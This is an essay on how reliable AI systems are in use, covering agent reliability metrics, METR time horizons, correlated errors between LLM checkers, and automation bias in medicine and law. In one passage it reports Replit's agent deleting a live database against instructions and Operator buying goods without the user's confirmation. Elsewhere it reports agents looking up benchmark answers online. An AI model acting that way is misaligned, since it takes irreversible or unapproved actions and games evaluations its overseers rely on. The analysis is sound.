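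LeCun's answer did not depend on whether the proof was right. He asked why a supposed superintelligence still could not match an 8-year-old at physical tasks, or drive a car anywhere and in any conditions, as most 17-year-olds learn to do with about 20 hours of practice. Some readers replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of prior training and that driverless taxis already carry customers. The first reply is fair, and it also counts against using 20 hours to measure how efficiently people learn. The second misses his point, because those taxis work only in chosen areas. Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of an ability to drive. But ARC-AGI-3 had looked like evidence of a missing ability too, and most of that gap closed within six months. A current weakness is therefore poor evidence of a permanent one unless someone can explain why more training will not remove it.

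Error floors are harder to judge from this record, because most of the tests report only average success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction to its model in March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's stricter horizon, at 80 per cent success, was doubling about every four months.

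Growth in the 80 per cent horizon suggests that dependability is improving along with skill. But a system that fails one task in five is still far less dependable than most serious uses require. The horizon also does not show whether the system clearly failed to produce an answer or gave a confident wrong one that a busy person would have accepted.

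## How do capable systems fail when they are put to use?

Two AI systems with the same average score can differ greatly in how easily people can predict which tasks they will fail. Over the past two years, leading systems have become much more capable, but their failures have become only somewhat easier to predict. How much harm those failures cause depends on how serious the mistakes are, who checks the work, and whether the checker is prone to the same mistakes.

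### What an average hides

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the abilities of LLMs as a jagged landscape. LLMs excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on others that look much the same. It is therefore unsafe to test a few of an LLM's skills and infer the rest, as an examiner can with a person. Someone who can do advanced mathematics, for example, can almost certainly do a school exercise.

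One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small. The remark doesn't affect the total, but a model that treats it as a reason to subtract five will answer 185. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Mitchell also notes that a model may answer a question perfectly but struggle when it is reworded in a way that means the same to a person.

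Systems can also fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. A neural network described in 2018 classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which often appeared next to malignant lesions but not next to benign ones. It would have scored well on any test photographs collected in the same way, so a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture could not have told from the score that the network might mistake benign lesions for malignant ones. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier ones during training.

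A system's average performance can change with the mix of work, even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right about 99 per cent of common cases and 20 per cent of rare ones. If one case in twenty is rare, it is right about 95 per cent of the time. In a specialist clinic where half the cases are rare, it is right about 60 per cent of the time.

Most of Mitchell's examples involve models that developers have since replaced. Particular gaps can close quickly, as the gap in ARC-AGI-3 scores did, but the unevenness has lasted longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*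 (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, so this gap is unsurprising, but it may not be permanent.

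### Measuring reliability separately

Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear reactors have long distinguished reliability from average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. The February preprint covered 14 models, and the version for the machine-learning conference ICML covers 15 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

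| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost and computation are from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools crash or time out |
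| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
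| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a customer, looks up records, and may issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random with a probability of one in five, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Another LLM, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity.

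Outcome consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that correctly approves the same refund request three times and refuses it twice scores close to 0. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency rather than skill.

The preprint's version of this formula mistakenly gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same result, so each old score is the share of tasks on which they did. On the airline tasks, the scores in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranged from 0.31 to 0.77, so the least consistent agent had the same result in all five runs on only 8 of the 26 tasks. The old scores for GAIA, in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. With the corrected formula and newer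 models, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores of 0.55 to 0.87 across both benchmarks.

### Did reliability really lag?

Accuracy rose steeply over 24 months of releases, while reliability rose only a little. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

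The overall score is an equal average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was high from the beginning, with even the least accurate agent scoring 0.92, so a third of the total had little room to rise. This makes progress look slower than it was. Predictability has the opposite effect because it is measured with the Brier score, which depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of it. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy. Some of the rise in reliability may therefore be a rise in accuracy.

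Outcome consistency is hard to interpret because an agent that fails at nearly everything is also very consistent. The three agents with accuracy below 30 per cent score 0.69 to 0.80 for consistency, the five between 44 and 53 per cent score 0.55 to 0.73, and the five above 70 per cent score 0.71 to 0.87. Consistency seems to fall as agents become able to do some tasks some of the time, and to rise again as they master those tasks. If so, further gains in accuracy may improve consistency more than the overall trend suggests.

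Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that harder benchmarks will keep replacing the ones agents master. This reply is reasonable for new kinds of work, but less convincing for a fixed job such as handling airline refunds, which doesn't get harder every time a model improves.

Most agents coped well with crashed tools, but several did much worse when someone reworded the task, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. The newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score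 because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster once would still have an excellent average.

Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. A model that succeeds on 75 per cent of its tasks and reports 75 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence does not distinguish the successes from the failures, so a supervisor must check every task or accept the errors.

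Some of the study's results rest on only twenty-six tasks, each benchmark used only one harness, and GPT-4o may overlook some of the same violations as the models it judges. The first harness had faults that affected the scores. Some agents found GAIA's answers online, and a missing software component made them fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these faults for the final version. The study does not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

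In *New Paper*, a summary of their own work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that extending their results in a straight line gives perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before unpredictable errors stop mattering, and they doubt that LLM agents are on course for it. That standard seems sensible where a mistake can kill someone, but the forecast is a judgment that their data cannot settle.

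### The price of a stricter standard

METR's time horizons also show how quickly performance falls when a higher success rate is required. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The 50 per cent figure is very uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes METR's 95 per cent confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

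METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the length of a task doubles. Two points determine such a curve, so it is possible to calculate what it implies for stricter standards:

- 50 per cent success: 4 hours 49 minutes
- 80 per cent success: 27 minutes
- 95 per cent success: about 2 minutes
- 99 per cent success: about 7 seconds

The last two figures should not be taken literally. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus rightly complains that there are no measurements at 95 or 99 per cent, and he considers 50 per cent a low bar for a technology whose main problem is reliability. But without that data, he can't know how poor the results at 99 per cent would be.

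There is also evidence that the curve has the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take a person 2 minutes were hardly easier than tasks that take 30. The 80 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 lies near the end of this flat stretch, where a small change in ability can move the horizon by many minutes. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed in the raw results that the model had succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but on about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Length is evidently a rough guide to how hard a task will be for an AI system, as one would expect if its abilities are jagged.

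Newer models have longer horizons at both standards, but these are hard to measure well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Lee adds that the test tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas a task at work often depends on other people, and its goal may change halfway through. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found from internal OpenAI data that the 80 per cent horizon on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Growth could still have been fast, because those extrapolations were very steep.

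### Seventy steps

A popular calculation shows why long tasks are difficult. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing 70 steps is 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 49 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 93 per cent. Majumdar makes the same point about mistakes accumulating over tokens.

TinyFish's *The exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* accepts the calculation as roughly right but objects that no single rate applies to every step. The objection is sound, because some steps are trivial and others are hard, and errors tend to gather in particular tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of the steps in the other half. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average, but it now completes about 62 per cent of its tasks. Errors can also make later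 errors more likely. An agent that misreads a customer's booking in the second step may carry out the next 68 steps correctly, but on the wrong booking.

Checking changes the result more. Suppose a checker catches nine errors in ten, and the agent retries each of those steps once. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as any other, the agent completes about 93 per cent of its 70-step tasks. If half of the second attempts repeat the mistake, it completes about 68 per cent.

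| Assumption about a 70-step task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Errors on 1% of steps, all independent | 49% |
| The same average, with all errors in half of the tasks | 62% |
| A checker catches 90% of errors, and half of the retries repeat the mistake | 68% |
| The same checker, with retries as good as first attempts | 93% |

Retrying also complicates the case for consistency. Suppose one agent has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues consider the second far easier to manage, because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. That is true if nobody can check the results. But with a perfect checker and five attempts at each task, the first agent completes 99 per cent of tasks, while the second still completes only 60 per cent.

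None of this helps when a step cannot be undone. In 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a software company, deleted a live database after being told not to. That year OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without the user's confirmation. Rereading the instructions before such a step would help, but retrying it would not reverse the harm. People who deploy agents can prevent a good deal of harm by requiring a person's approval for deletions and payments and letting the agent retry everything else.

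### Checkers with the same blind spot

Adding checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same errors, 10 per cent still get through.

When checkers share only some of their blind spots, the result is closer to the worst case than one might guess. Suppose half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot. Those errors, 5 per cent of the total, get past all three checkers, and the other misses add almost nothing, so the combined miss rate is about 5 per cent, some fifty times the figure for independent checkers. Adding a hundred more checkers of the same kind would not lower it noticeably.

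Different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random mistakes on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More worryingly, so did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

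Some of this agreement probably has a harmless cause. A question with one tempting wrong answer will mislead people in the same way, and better models may get only the trickiest questions wrong. But the cause makes little difference to someone who uses one LLM to check another, because the checker will miss a shared error either way. A checker that works by a different method, such as a program that runs the code, a database that contains the real court cases, or a person with first-hand knowledge of the patient, offers better protection because it is likely to make different errors.

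Correlated failure also makes the worst case larger. If a thousand clinics each independently make a certain mistake once a year, two or three make it on a typical day. If they all use one system that makes the mistake whenever a particular drug label changes, the yearly average may be the same, but all thousand make it in the same week. Hospitals and regulators can handle a few mistakes a day much more easily than a thousand in a week.

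### The comparison with people

Defenders of AI reply that people make mistakes too, and that the fair comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the work. They add that machines' error rates fall with each generation. The reply is right in principle, since demanding perfection from a machine could mean leaving the work to people even when that is more dangerous, but how well it holds depends on the field.

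In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. The case, Mata v. Avianca, received worldwide publicity, but people kept submitting invented material to courts. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had passed 500 court decisions involving AI-invented material before the end of 2025. That total includes only cases that somebody noticed, and courts handle millions of filings, so it is not an error rate. It could also rise while the models improve, because more people use them.

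In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools search real legal documents before they answer, yet each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The definition of hallucination included citing a real case for something it doesn't support, which human lawyers also do. But lawyers rarely invent a case, so a judge used to human mistakes may not think to check for invented ones. The rates may well have fallen since those tests. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute, so most of these failures were preventable, and lawyers skipped the check more because they trusted the tools than because of the model's limits.

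Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow that. When he sued, the company argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. A human employee could have made the same mistake, and the airline would have been liable for that too, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake to many more people. In 2024, New York City's official chatbot for businesses was also recommending things that were against the law.

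In medicine, LLMs can do well alone and still fail to help the people who consult them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Working alone, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same LLMs named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Much of the gap arose because people left out symptoms or did not take up a correct suggestion. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical examinations would not show that they do, since the old ones already did well on those.

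A study in Kenya had a better result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. An LLM reviewed the clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with this tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Still, the arrangement is sensible. The clinician knew the patient and made the decision, and the model only had to catch what a busy person might miss, so each could make up for some of the other's errors.

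The reply is strongest for driverless cars, which also use deep learning, although an LLM does not usually do the driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crash rates over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but regulators require it to report its crashes, and the difference is too large to dismiss. The study provides less evidence about deaths. American drivers overall cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over 56.7 million miles.

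Even a system that performs better than people on average can fail in ways that people seldom do. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Most drivers would have known not to move. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but a fault in shared software puts every car in the fleet at risk of doing it.

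Shared software has a corresponding advantage, since one successful correction improves every car, while each new human driver has to learn from the beginning. But the cars can also fail at the same time. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. The company explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. This safeguard had worked when requests came one at a time, but during the power cut so many cars needed the same few employees at once that the requests piled up.

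## Why do people trust these systems more than they should?

Most safeguards against an AI system's mistakes depend on a person checking its work. That person has to know when to doubt the system, which people found hard long before LLMs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to stop noticing its errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of software that reads heart traces. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs.

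*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They distinguish complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting it without an independent check). They attribute both to how people divide their attention. For instance, a pilot with several things to watch will look least often at the instrument that has never been wrong.

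Overreliance means following a system when your own judgment would have been better, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. A user with calibrated trust scrutinises the advice as closely as its accuracy warrants. Knowing the system's average accuracy isn't enough for this, because someone who accepts everything a tool produces on the grounds that it is right nine times in ten will still pass on every wrong answer.

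### Fluent answers and selective checks

A person who explains something fluently and in detail often knows the subject, so listeners reasonably treat fluency as evidence of knowledge. Fluency is much weaker evidence in an LLM, which learns from so much text that it writes well whether or not it has the facts.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in the answers of three LLMs with the models' own confidence. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were generally worse than the models at judging how likely an answer was to be right. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, this gap narrowed for all three models, and so did the gap in telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the misplaced trust therefore comes from wording that leaves out doubts the developers could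 have measured and passed on.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Deference was particularly strong among physicians who saw an LLM's explanation first, although the researchers had expected less of this effect in experienced clinicians. A clinic could reduce the effect by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, though this would take some extra time.

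A user's experience may not correct a false impression of a tool, because it is a small and unrepresentative sample. If a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a new user checks 20 answers, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that all 20 are right. Even 20 right answers in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent. The sample is also likely to make the tool look more accurate than it is, because people check the answers they already know how to check, and those tend to concern common cases.

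Researchers have deliberately created this kind of false confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists misclassified mammograms when the suggested category was wrong.

Users cannot detect some errors from their own conversations. In a trial with 1,298 people, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but an LLM told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither saw the other's answer, so neither could notice that the advice depended on trivial differences in wording. Another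 participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Doctors with a wrong adviser

In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately gave doctors bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which were unaltered for one group. For the other group, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

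Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

The trial had no group without access to AI, so it can't support the researchers' claim that automation bias caused the whole difference. Physicians in the second group may have scored lower partly because false advice misled them and partly because they lacked the good advice that helped the others. The trial does show that a 20-hour course was not enough to make bad advice harmless.

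*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recording each doctor's answers before they saw any advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answers of CORA, an LLM assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

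Chanda and colleagues measure reliance with two rates, and a perfect user would score 100 per cent on both. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, doctors switched to the right answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time. Blind deference would have pushed the second rate towards zero, so these doctors were using judgment. But that judgment depended heavily on the citations:

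| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The bottom row is alarming because citations are the usual remedy for hallucination. But it rests on only 48 decisions, and the doctors who made them also rated the citations. A doctor whom CORA had already persuaded may have read the source more generously. If so, the doctor's favorable view of the citation was more a result of the mistake than its cause.

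Pathologists were harder to sway in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in about 7 per cent of all assessments. The share must have been higher among assessments where the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

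### Rarer errors, fewer checks

Experimenters usually plant many errors, because otherwise they would need a very large number of cases to measure how often people miss them. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial contained an error, as did 30 per cent of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists. Participants in such trials have more reason to stay alert than someone whose tool fails once a month, so the results may understate how often people miss errors at work.

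A less alert user can cancel out much of an improvement in the tool. Suppose an older tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its user, who has learned to be wary, catches 80 per cent of the errors. Suppose a better tool is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but its user has relaxed and catches 20 per cent of the errors, and people use it ten times as often because it is more useful.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
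|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors the tool makes | 100 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| Errors the user catches | 80 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 20 (2% of uses) | 160 (1.6% of uses) |

The tool makes 80% fewer errors per use, but the rate of errors that reach the world falls by only 20%. If people use it ten times as much, total harm rises eightfold, assuming each error does the same damage.

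The total number of serious errors has fallen if people used to do the additional 9,000 jobs and made serious mistakes more than about 1.6 per cent of the time. It has risen if nobody did those jobs before, or if the people who did them made serious mistakes less often than that. The new uses may also have higher stakes, because when a tool rarely fails, people begin to trust it with medicines and payments. The table leaves out the benefits of the 10,000 uses, which could easily outweigh the harm when the task is drafting letters.

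Some loss of vigilance is also rational. If checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake if there is one, a user of the older tool finds one error for every 20 minutes of checking. A user of the better tool needs 100 minutes per error, and a user of a tool that is wrong once in a thousand times needs more than 33 hours. Spending that long would be worthwhile to catch a fatal dose, but not a typing mistake. The bias is that people relax equally in both cases, because a long run of correct answers feels the same however much harm the next mistake would do.

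### Skills that may fade

Someone checking an AI's work also needs to be able to do that work themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that AI erodes clinical skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced a deep-learning system to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

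A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, suggests otherwise. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their gain disappeared once the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

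The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about five points, so it only just excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests they did not rely on it much, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. Together, the studies make a large and rapid loss of skill doubtful. Neither covers the effects over years, or on doctors who train with AI from the start and have no earlier skill to fall back on.

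### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether a system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

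The slowdown itself is out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and newer tools, the ten who had also taken part in the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI and the newcomers were 4 per cent faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results very weak evidence and probably too low, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thinks AI now likely speeds such programmers up.

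People may have continued to overestimate how much AI helps them after the slowdown ended. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people who use AI at work reported a median threefold gain in speed, and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they had the earlier result in mind. Nobody measured the respondents' real gains, so the survey cannot show how accurate their estimates were. Still, the first trial is a warning against treating users' satisfaction as evidence of a real gain, because the programmers had just done the work, in a field they knew thoroughly, and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

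### From a test score to a job

Buyers who can't test a system themselves often rely on its benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis, examines what such scores are evidence of. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A model may do well on a mathematics benchmark because it is good at mathematics, but it may also have seen the questions during training, or the answer key may contain mistakes.

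Psychologists deal with imperfect tests by giving many of them and looking for a few underlying abilities that explain the pattern of scores. Kearns points out that this fails with LLMs because large models do better than small ones at nearly everything, so the main "ability" it finds largely reflects the model's size. His alternative treats size as one influence on several abilities, and each score as a noisy measure of those abilities. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws.

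Kearns also hopes that many flawed tests will average out to a reliable estimate. But a flaw that all the tests share will not average out. If every medical benchmark consists of tidy examination questions, a thousand of them will still measure only how well a system answers such questions, though they will measure it very precisely.

Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations, that covered the conditions in their ten scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions, while people who used the same model for the matching scenario scored below 20. Across models and scenarios, the two kinds of score were largely unrelated. When an LLM played the patient instead, it did better than the human participants, and its results only weakly predicted theirs.

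People using the models did worse than the models alone for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of their conversations with people, compared with about 95 per cent of the time when working alone. Second, people were little better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. About 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39 per cent of those on people's final lists. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or used what they already knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used the models.

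MedQA may be a valid test of medical knowledge, but it is a mistake to read it as a test of whether patients will end up with the right diagnosis, because that also depends on what they say and believe. To find that out, a hospital has to try the system with patients.

### The price of distrust

Many of Bean's participants ignored correct advice, so trusting too much was not their only mistake. By Chanda's figures, doctors lost 61 correct answers by declining CORA's advice when it was right, and 17 by accepting it when it was wrong. They judged right and wrong advice nearly equally well, but CORA was right far more often, so they lost more than three times as many answers through distrust as through trust. A campaign to make these doctors more sceptical could easily have lowered their accuracy, though a wrong treatment and a missed correction may do different amounts of harm.

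An earlier trial had a similar result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to an LLM improves doctors' diagnoses. The trial involved 50 physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Those with an LLM scored a median of 76 per cent and those without one scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

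These comparisons favor the machine, which cannot examine patients, because they use written cases that already contain the relevant facts. They still undermine the assumption that adding a human always makes a system safer, since a doctor who overrules good advice as readily as bad adds errors of her own.

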